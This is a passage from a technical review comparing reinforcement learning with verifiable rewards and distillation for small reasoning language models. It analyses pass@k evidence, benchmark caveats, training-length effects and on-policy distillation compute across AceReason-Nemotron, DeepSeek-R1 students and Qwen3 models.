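Chen and colleagues examined the same question using AceReason-Nemotron. They drew 1,024 responses from the 7B model and from its starting model for every problem in LiveCodeBench v6. The trained model stayed about 10 points ahead from k = 1 to k = 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, the gap should have narrowed as k increased.

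They also looked for problems that the 7B student failed in all 64 attempts but the trained model solved at least once. They found 30 in LiveCodeBench v5 and 23 in v6, but only 3 in AIME 2024. For the 14B model, they report one additional AIME problem.

The follow-up, AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, started from a stronger model and shows the same difference between code and mathematics. On AIME 2025, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On LiveCodeBench v6, it was still 5 points at k = 128, and the trained model solved more than ten extra problems on each of v5 and v6. Liu and colleagues also found that versions trained only on mathematics beat their starting models on code at large k, so the gains on code can't all come from practice on similar programming problems.

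For the 1.5B student, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* gives DeepScaleR's gains at three values of k.

| Benchmark | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

The AIME 2024 row is consistent with pure sharpening. If the success rate on 10 of the 30 problems rose from 40% to 67% and the rest stayed the same, the gain would be 9.0 points at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 10. On AIME 2025, the gain at k = 1 is smaller, but half of it remains at k = 10. DeepScaleR could have learned something more there, but 2.2 points is less than one problem. Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, since a problem with a 5% success rate has a pass@10 of only 40%.

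Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that training does not reduce the variety of solutions, because they find that pass@k falls only when pass@1 falls too. Two of their own results don't quite fit this. On AMC 2023, DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points at k = 1 but lost 1.7 at k = 10. On AIME 2024, II-Thought gained 2.5 points at k = 1 but lost 3.6 at k = 10. Each loss amounts to about one problem, so these results are weak evidence of a real decline.

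### Answers that a model can guess

Since AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, random guessing would find the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems, or about 19 of the 30. With 64 attempts, this falls to 6%, but a model can usually narrow the range. If it narrows the range to 20 plausible values that include the answer and picks one at random each time, it has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. Guessing helps the weaker model more at large k, because the stronger one already solves more of the problems properly. Liu and colleagues attribute the fading of their AIME gain to this. Guessing is much less likely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

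Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in two ways. First, they had a 7B base model answer the AIME 2024 problems without working, and removed the ones it sometimes got right. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. Second, for each model, they read the solutions to the problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had a valid solution to 5 of 6 such problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model to 4 of 6. So base models sometimes find real solutions to hard problems, though six problems are too few to show how often a high pass@k is due to luck.

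Wen, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia (2025) made the check on reasoning part of the score in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written working), uses the same estimator but replaces c with the number of responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. An 8B model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts by hand.

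On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained by the DAPO method. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to K = 1,024. By that measure, the two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also soon found sound solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva Math, which contains many physics problems.

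The judge's errors matter more as K grows. If 5% of a model's responses reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts one in twenty of them, the model has a 92% chance of appearing to solve the problem soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts. This error favours the base model, so it can't explain the gap. However, the gap could arise if the judge tends to reject sound solutions written in the base model's terser style. The team also reports results for majority and unanimous verdicts, which limits errors that vary between verdicts but not a consistent preference for one style.

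Wen, Liu and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let q be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a response with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

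When α exceeds β, the average is positive for sound reasoning and negative for faulty reasoning. This explains why sound reasoning should become more common, provided the model already produces some sound responses. In the paper's run, progress was slow even on easy training problems. After 180 steps, nearly all the answers were right, but a substantial share of the solutions behind them still contained errors.

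Guessing can't explain the whole disagreement, because it should hardly matter on code. DeepCoder-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B both started from R1's 14B student. In tests on LiveCodeBench v5 with a 32K limit, Yue and colleagues found that DeepCoder's advantage disappeared at large k, while Chen and colleagues found that AceReason's persisted up to k = 64. Differences in training probably explain some of this. AceReason was trained on mathematics first and gained more at k = 1, and its developers say they used stricter tests for its code rewards.

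### Responses that run out of room

Truncation can make a problem look unsolvable at any k. If a student needs 40,000 tokens to solve a problem and the limit is 32,768, its pass@1,024 is 0, even though it may be able to solve the problem with a higher limit. Training that shortens its solutions enough to fit would then make the problem count as newly solvable, even if the student had learned no new way to solve it.

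Truncation at 32K seems to matter little for the 14B student, since Agentica's test at 64K did not raise its accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5. That test measured single-attempt accuracy averaged over all problems, so a few hard problems might still benefit from a longer limit. Chen and colleagues ran their 1,024-attempt test on the 7B student but did not repeat it with a longer limit. Doing so would be a useful check on the 23 problems in v6. Solving a problem in fewer tokens helps users, but it is different from finding a solution the student could never have written.

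### What "unsolvable" means after a finite number of attempts

No number of failures shows that a success rate is exactly zero. If all 64 of 64 attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If all 1,024 of 1,024 attempts fail, it could still be as high as 0.29%.

This creates apparent gains even when the model hasn't changed. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. If evaluators ran the same model in two sets of 64 attempts, the problem would have a 25% chance of going from unsolved to solved, and an equal chance of going from solved to unsolved. A list of newly solved problems is therefore hard to interpret without a list of newly lost ones. Some or all of the 3 problems on AIME 2024 could be apparent gains of this kind.

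The results on code are more convincing. Yue and colleagues count 279 problems in the period that LiveCodeBench v5 covers. The 30 newly solved problems are 11% of these, about the same as the 10-point gap in pass@k that Chen and colleagues found. The gap would have been smaller if the trained model had also lost many problems. On v6, the gap persists at 1,024 attempts, which is almost always enough to solve a problem with a 1% success rate. The student's success rate on the problems that only the trained model solves must therefore be around 0.1% or less, which for most practical purposes means it can't solve them.

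*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends routinely reporting these losses, along with how often the starting model solved each problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In its experiments with a method for protecting rare solutions, most of the benefit came from not losing problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. An average at k = 1 would not show this.

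### Training length and the choice of problems

The findings may conflict because the runs with negative results were too short. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, the NVIDIA team behind the long 1.5B run suspected that earlier projects had trained on a single subject and stopped before the model began to explore. But Yue and colleagues found that longer training made matters worse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

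| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 points on the others, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. In a related test, sampling at a higher temperature to undo the loss of entropy recovered only a little. AceReason-Nemotron trained on 49,000 mathematics problems and dropped most of the easy ones in its later stages, so the number of steps may matter less than how often training repeats problems the model has already mastered.

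Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, develop this idea. (This is a different group from NVIDIA's.) The rate at which pass@k rises with p is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that it fails all 256 attempts is practically zero. So when one rollout in a group of 8 succeeds, getting better at that problem probably won't raise pass@256. Further training on it can still make the model's solutions more alike, which reduces its chances on other problems. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

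A model can become able to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. Early in the same run, the model solved some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, but it later lost a larger number. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses. A better test updated the model only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts, using a loss that penalises failed attempts, because plain GRPO provides no training signal for such groups. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks.

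Chen, Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that favours problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% (16 problems) to 63.3% (19), while GRPO lowered it to 46.7% (14). On the other three benchmarks, the method's pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's, so there it mostly prevented losses. The method gave up some accuracy at k = 1.

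Their argument is incomplete because it covers only an update's effect on the problem that produced it. AceReason-Nemotron learned only from problems it already solved in some rollouts. By their argument, it should not have improved at large k, but it did on LiveCodeBench, as did the version of its successor trained only on mathematics. Learning from one problem can evidently help a model solve another.

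### How more reliable steps can lead to new solutions

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A solution succeeds only if every step is correct, so its chance of success falls rapidly as the number of steps grows. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the solution succeeds 0.08% of the time and pass@64 is 5%. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the solution succeeds 12% of the time and pass@64 is nearly 100%. The model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

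Real steps are not independent, and a model can often go back and correct a mistake. Even so, the example shows that making a model more reliable can also make new problems solvable. It fits the models distilled from R1 well, because they have already been trained on long solutions. They may know most of the steps and still fail to complete 20 in a row without an error. A base model that has never learned some of the steps would gain less from the same training.

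Other results from 2026 are mixed and small. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning makes essentially no new problems solvable. Its run on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop of one problem on a 30-problem test. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the 1B model OLMo-2 through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as proof that the model already had the knowledge. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect reasoning errors, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint. But the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

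## Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning when models have had both

DeepSeek concluded from its own experiments that small models do better with distillation than with reinforcement learning. A few months later, Chen and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning can ultimately achieve better results, at least in models with 14B or more parameters. Their evidence was AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which had learned from R1's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method is better. It can help answer narrower questions, such as what to do next with a distilled model.

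### DeepSeek's experiment

DeepSeek trained two models from Qwen2.5-32B. One is the distilled 32B student. The other, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, had only reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, for more than 10,000 steps with 512 rollouts each. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both models and for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
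|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation only | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model leads by 25.6 points on AIME 2024 and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench. A single response from it is more accurate than a majority vote over 64 responses from the other model.

DeepSeek had even more trouble with smaller models. Its early attempts at reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7B model or a 16B model, and their responses became longer but repetitive. A separate run did better, raising Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scores 55.5%, but it is built on a newer base model.

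These results are good evidence that a group with access to R1 should not start a small model with reinforcement learning alone. They are weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because R1 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning. In effect, DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning on a 32B model with reinforcement learning on a 671B model followed by distillation into a 32B model. DeepSeek similarly wrote that progress beyond existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also gave no GPU hours for either 32B model, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute.

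### Four questions with different answers

A model that has had both stages belongs to neither side of DeepSeek's comparison. Its score includes what it learned from the teacher, so a win for that model is not a win for reinforcement learning over distillation. Nor is it a win for distillation, since the distilled student alone scored lower. The disagreement is easier to follow as four separate questions:

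- Does a base model gain more from distillation or from reinforcement learning?
- Does a distilled model gain more from further distillation or from reinforcement learning?
- Which method gains more for the same compute if the teacher already exists?
- Which gains more if the cost of training the teacher also counts?

The teacher's cost can decide whether distillation or reinforcement learning is cheaper. DeepSeek reports using 101,000 GPU hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero (an earlier version trained without supervised fine-tuning), 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or about $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, excluding the pretraining of the base model. A university group that downloads R1 avoids this cost, while a company that must build its own teacher has to pay it but can spread it over every student it trains.

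Some of the computation used for distillation may also be avoidable. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains students on the many scored responses that a teacher produces during its own reinforcement learning. Distillation normally discards these responses and has the finished teacher generate new ones.

### Dividing up the gain of a 7B model

Crediting each training stage with the points it added to one model's score may be misleading. In the case of AceReason-Nemotron-7B, the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores about 21% on AIME 2024.

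| Stage | AIME 2024 | Added | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 21 | – | – |
| After distillation | 55.5 | 34.5 | 72% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 13.5 | 28% |

Some of the 34.5 points may reflect the base model's 4,096-token limit, since the other two tests allowed 32,768. Chen and colleagues label the 69.0% figure "math-only RL" in one table, but it belongs to the final model, which had also trained on code.

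Even if measured perfectly, each method's share of the improvement would not show how effective that method is, because the shares depend on which method is applied first. Both methods can teach a model to put its answer in the right format, check its work and try a second approach, and the gains from these skills are credited to whichever method comes first.

As a hypothetical example, if reinforcement learning alone had taken the base model to 45%, and distilling it afterwards had brought it to the same 69%, each step would have added 24 points. Averaging the gains over the two orders would credit distillation with about 29 points and reinforcement learning with about 19. In practice, training in this second order might produce a different final score, because imitating R1 could overwrite part of what the model had learned on its own.

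The comparison also depends on the unit used, even when the underlying scores are the same. The base model fails 79% of the time. Distillation removes 44% of those failures, and reinforcement learning then removes 30% of those that remain. Measured this way, the second stage looks much less minor.

The table shows that, in this one pair of runs, the second stage raised the AIME 2024 score of R1's 7B student by about 13 points. The 34.5 points are likewise specific to DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples, and other groups have distilled further.

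### More distillation as the alternative

NVIDIA's OpenMath-Nemotron models show what a larger mathematical distillation effort can achieve. The scores below come from Chen and colleagues, who took most of them from the models' developers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 7B student | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
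| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 74.8 | 61.2 | – |
| R1's 14B student | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 76.3 | 63.0 | 19.3 |

At 7B, the model trained with distillation alone scores higher in mathematics than the one trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, by 5.8 points on AIME 2024 and 7.6 on AIME 2025. At 14B, the model trained with both scores higher, by 2.3 and 4.4 points. Chen and colleagues infer that the better method depends on model size and subject, and that reinforcement learning offers more at 14B and above.

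The AIME 2024 scores suggest that reinforcement learning overtook OpenMath-Nemotron at 14B because R1's 14B student began only 6.6 points behind, whereas the 7B student began 19.3 behind. Reinforcement learning added less at 14B than at 7B, 8.9 points against 13.5. On AIME 2025 it added more at 14B, 17.2 points against 14.6, so the two exams give conflicting evidence about whether it works better on bigger models. The 2.3-point lead at 14B on AIME 2024 is also well within the uncertainty from the choice of problems, since the exam has only 30.

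A more interesting pattern is that OpenMath-Nemotron barely improves with size on AIME 2024. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions score 74.8%, 76.3% and 76.5%. Projects of this kind used solutions written by R1 or by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which score 79.8% and 79.5%. A student that learns only by imitation may well level off a little below its teacher. AceReason-Nemotron-14B doesn't pass R1 on either AIME exam, but it does on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, by 46.4% to 41.7%. (The R1 score there comes from a public leaderboard, so the test settings may differ.)

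In code, NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron models score close to AceReason-Nemotron, though they too were trained by distillation alone and specialise in programming. On LiveCodeBench v5, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron scores 51.3% at 7B and 59.4% at 14B, compared with 51.8% and 61.1% for AceReason-Nemotron. So in each subject, a specialised distilled model can compete with one that has had reinforcement learning. AceReason-Nemotron's clearer advantage is that one model handles both subjects, though part of that breadth comes from its distillation data.

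None of these pairs had equal resources. The developers used different problems and different numbers of examples, and Chen and colleagues don't give their total compute. The comparison shows that further distillation is a serious alternative to reinforcement learning, especially at 7B, but not which method makes better use of a given amount of compute.

### The same reinforcement learning from different starting models

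Liu and colleagues reversed the comparison in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, keeping the reinforcement learning the same and changing the distillation before it. Their students started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also the base of DeepSeek's 7B student, and learned from R1's responses to a pool of 383,000 mathematics and programming problems.

The researchers built seven training sets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. The model trained on the fifth set, v5, matched DeepSeek's distilled model in mathematics and beat it in code. The seventh set, v7, had about as many problems as v6 but nearly twice as many responses to each, and it produced a better model than v5 did. Accuracy kept rising for five or six passes through the data. DeepSeek had stopped after two or three, so its distilled models may have had room to improve through distillation alone.

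A regression on the seven results suggests that adding new problems helps more than adding responses to old ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of problems raised average accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for the logarithm of responses per problem. The formula has three constants fitted to only seven data points, and the two quantities grew together in the later sets, so the ranking is more believable than the estimated effect sizes.

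The group then gave the v5 model, the v7 model and DeepSeek's student the same mathematics training. The v7 model's lead over v5 on AIME 2024 narrowed from 6.6 points before reinforcement learning to 1.6 points afterwards. On LiveCodeBench v5, it narrowed from 5.5 points to 1.6.

The extra distillation therefore added 6.6 points if training stopped there, but only 1.6 if reinforcement learning followed. The gap also narrowed in JustRL's two runs, where the stronger starting model led by 29 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and by 17 after it.

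The model that started stronger still ended higher, though that isn't certain on AIME 2024 alone, where the 1.6-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors with 64 responses per problem. Liu and colleagues also saw the v7 model level off in the last stage. The gap may have narrowed partly because the stronger model had fewer problems left that it could learn to solve.

The result is different when the comparison is with DeepSeek's distilled model. The two AceReason projects trained their final models on the same problems with nearly the same recipe, so comparing their scores shows how much the better starting model helped after the full reinforcement learning stage.

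| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 55.5 → 69.0 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 37.6 → 51.8 | 34.1 → 44.1 |
| NVIDIA's 7B student (v7) | 62.0 → 72.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 | 43.8 → 52.1 |
| Lead of NVIDIA's student | 6.5 → 3.6 | 9.4 → 11.2 | 11.2 → 5.4 | 9.7 → 8.0 |

The lead grew on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can't close the gap when the starting models differ greatly in quality. But the v5 model, which had started at about the same level in mathematics as DeepSeek's student, did catch up with v7. A starting score evidently doesn't capture everything that matters for later training. The v5 and v7 models learned from similar problems, which may have given them something in common that DeepSeek's student lacked.

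These runs also weaken the case that 7B models should rely on distillation alone. AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B scores 2.2 points lower than OpenMath-Nemotron-7B on AIME 2024 but 3.6 points higher on AIME 2025, and it is also strong at programming. Its developers achieved these results by doing more of both distillation and reinforcement learning.

### R1's part in the reinforcement learning stage

The second stage of AceReason-Nemotron, reinforcement learning, was not fully independent of the teacher. The model did not imitate text written by R1 in this stage, but R1 was used to select the problems it trained on.

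Many of the mathematics problems came from scanned web pages and had wrong answers or garbled statements. Chen and colleagues gave R1 up to eight attempts at each problem and kept it only if the majority answer matched the reference. Many of the discarded problems that R1 consistently failed were, on inspection, ambiguous or badly scanned. They also dropped problems that R1 answered in under 2,000 tokens, which they considered too easy, and removed some of those that took 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

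Each code problem had a difficulty level from 0 to 8, equal to the number of times R1 failed it in eight attempts. In the first code stage, the 7B model trained on problems up to level 5 and the 14B model on problems up to level 7. Level 8 problems, which R1 never solved, were left out altogether.

This took a lot of computing. At eight attempts each, the 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems that remained after filtering would account for about 460,000 R1 responses, more than half the number of examples in DeepSeek's distillation set. The discarded problems would add more. A full account of the compute behind AceReason-Nemotron should include these responses as well as those used to distill the student.

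The filter also limits training to problems that R1 can solve. A problem that R1 can't solve could still provide a good reward if its reference answer is correct, and such problems might be the most useful ones for surpassing the teacher. Chen and colleagues excluded them because they had no easy way to distinguish very hard problems from faulty ones.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need this help. Skywork graded problem difficulty by each student's own attempts and reported gains of a similar size at 7B. An experiment meant to show what a model can achieve without a teacher would need to select problems this way and start from a model that had not been distilled.

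### Both methods on the same questions

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison closer to that ideal in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They mainly study how companies can stop others from copying their models, but they first needed to know which training method works better. They used the same questions and prompts for both methods on eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

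The teacher for distillation was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, except for the smallest student, which learned from a 1.5B model trained the same way. The teacher wrote one response per question, and each student trained on the responses for one epoch. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, and the models trained with it were either produced for the study or already published. Five of the models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, were also distilled and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

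| Base model | Base | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

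Reinforcement learning beats distillation for seven of the eight models, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The most likely reason is that the teacher was weaker. DeepSeek's teacher had 671 billion parameters and wrote solutions thousands of tokens long, while the teacher here had 14 billion and wrote short ones. A student gains less from imitating a weak teacher, but reinforcement learning on the student doesn't depend on the teacher.

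The distillation was also light, with one response per question and a single pass. DeepSeek and NVIDIA used far more, and Liu and colleagues found that more responses and more passes both helped. Reinforcement learning generated several responses to every question, so the two methods used the same questions but different amounts of compute. Reinforcement learning wins by 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but its other leads are only 1.0 to 4.5 points. The benchmark that the paper calls Minerva Math also appears to be the full MATH test set, which contains MATH-500, so two of the three benchmarks would measure nearly the same thing.

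The exception is especially relevant here because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base of R1's 7B student. Javaheri and colleagues found that it tends to write Python code in its answers and then make up the output, since it has no way to run the code. The invented output is often right, so reinforcement learning rewards the habit. Distillation removes it because the teacher's solutions contain no code. This gives distillation an advantage as a first stage for this model, because it can replace a mediocre way of working that reinforcement learning would only refine.

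All five models score higher with both kinds of training than with either alone. For the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, the margin over reinforcement learning alone is only half a point, which is too small to trust from one run each. For Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma, it is over 6 points. The models given both kinds of training had more training in total, so the comparison supports combining the methods but does not prove that the combination makes better use of compute.

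The same scores give a real example of how credit depends on order.

| Base model | Gain from reinforcement learning, starting from the base | Gain from reinforcement learning, after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning adds 30 points to the 1.5B Qwen base model but only 4 after distillation. Distillation can therefore teach most of what reinforcement learning teaches the base model. For Gemma, reinforcement learning adds more after distillation than before it, presumably because the base model solved so few problems that there was little to reinforce until distillation supplied some correct solutions. Javaheri and colleagues describe distillation as bootstrapping reinforcement learning, and their pass@k results fit that description.

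### Small reasoning models in 2026

Developers of small models now mostly use both methods. *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, follows the same sequence as AceReason-Nemotron but covers more subjects. NVIDIA fine-tuned 8B and 14B models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on responses, many of them from R1-0528, a later version of R1. It then applied reinforcement learning one subject at a time: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software repair.

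| Benchmark | 8B: before → after | 14B: before → after | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.6 → 89.5 | 86.9 → 89.7 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 → 80.1 | 81.1 → 83.3 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 → 74.3 | 66.1 → 77.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 71.1 | 63.1 → 74.6 | 73.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the 14B model outperforms its teacher, R1-0528, in programming, which it did not do after distillation alone. In mathematics it still scores below R1-0528, and reinforcement learning added only 2 to 3 points. The code stage accounts for at most 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench v6, so most of the programming gain came from the other stages. One of those stages took its rewards from a learned model of human preferences, so the total gain does not measure the effect of verifiable rewards alone.

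Another approach, on-policy distillation, puts the teacher inside the second stage, where it scores the student's own responses token by token. A common version minimises

$$\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where y is the student's response, v runs over possible next tokens, π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. The penalty is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own correction. No check of the final answer enters the formula, so the student can also learn its teacher's mistakes.

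*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of further distillation and reinforcement learning for an already-distilled model. Alibaba started with one distilled 8B model and trained it separately with each method.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
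| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The gain from reinforcement learning, 12.6 points on AIME 2024, is close to the gains of R1's 7B student. On-policy distillation added 19.4 points for a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours are far too few to include training the teacher. If a company had to build one at R1's reported cost of 147,000 hours, it would need to train about nine such students before the savings covered the expense. (The chips and teachers differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

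*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for the smaller models in Alibaba's vision-language family. These models first learn to imitate teacher models' responses, then are trained with on-policy distillation.

A later study found nearly the opposite. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted the arithmetic operations that training requires. (This Liu, at Salesforce, did not work on AceReason-Nemotron 1.1.) If the student has N_s parameters and the teacher N_t, the cost per generated token is roughly

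$$\text{GRPO: }10N_s\qquad\text{on-policy distillation: }10N_s+2N_t$$

The extra term is the compute the teacher uses to process the response. With a 32B teacher, each token takes nearly five times as much compute as in GRPO for a 1.7B student, and 1.8 times as much for an 8B student.

At equal compute and with the same number of rollouts per problem, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy than distillation from a separately trained teacher, even though the compute count excludes the teacher's training. When a 4B student trained on programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% on LiveCodeBench v6. Distillation peaked at 36.7% with an 8B teacher and 28.7% with a 32B teacher, after far more computation. The students' responses also tended to grow until they hit the length limit, which increased the compute needed for each step.

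To test conditions that should favour the teacher, the group selected problems that the 1.7B student had failed in all 32 attempts but a 4B teacher solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO still did better on similar held-out problems. GRPO can learn from these problems because a student that fails 32 times may still have a true success rate of up to about 9%, so later rollouts will sometimes succeed.

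Prior distillation doesn't seem to explain the conflict, although Alibaba's students had been through it and most of these were base models. When Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the test with a 4B student fine-tuned on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, and used QwQ-32B as the teacher, GRPO still did better. The number of rollouts may matter more. When the researchers cut distillation to one rollout per problem, it beat GRPO on mathematics but not on code or a mixture of subjects. Several earlier reports that distillation saves GPU hours had used different numbers of rollouts for the two methods.

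The choice of teacher matters more than its size. On-policy distillation worked reliably when the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. The student then matched that copy in mathematics with as little as a fiftieth of the computation GRPO had needed. This saves no computation for a single subject, because the trained copy already exists. A copy with no extra training is a poor teacher, even if it can read the worked solution. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that distilling from such a copy lowered the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models from 53.5% to 50.7% when teacher and student both used their reasoning mode.

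The saving in computation appears when one model has to learn several subjects. Developers can train a separate copy on each subject with reinforcement learning, then use on-policy distillation to merge the copies into a single student. In experiments by Liu, Li and colleagues, merging added 5.2% to the computation needed to train two specialists and 8.0% to that needed to train four. For mathematics and code, the whole procedure reached the accuracy of joint GRPO training with 42% less computation. Liu, Li and colleagues note that two recent large models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, use the same approach. NVIDIA has also moved in this direction. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists a successor to Nemotron-Cascade whose title includes both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation across several subjects.
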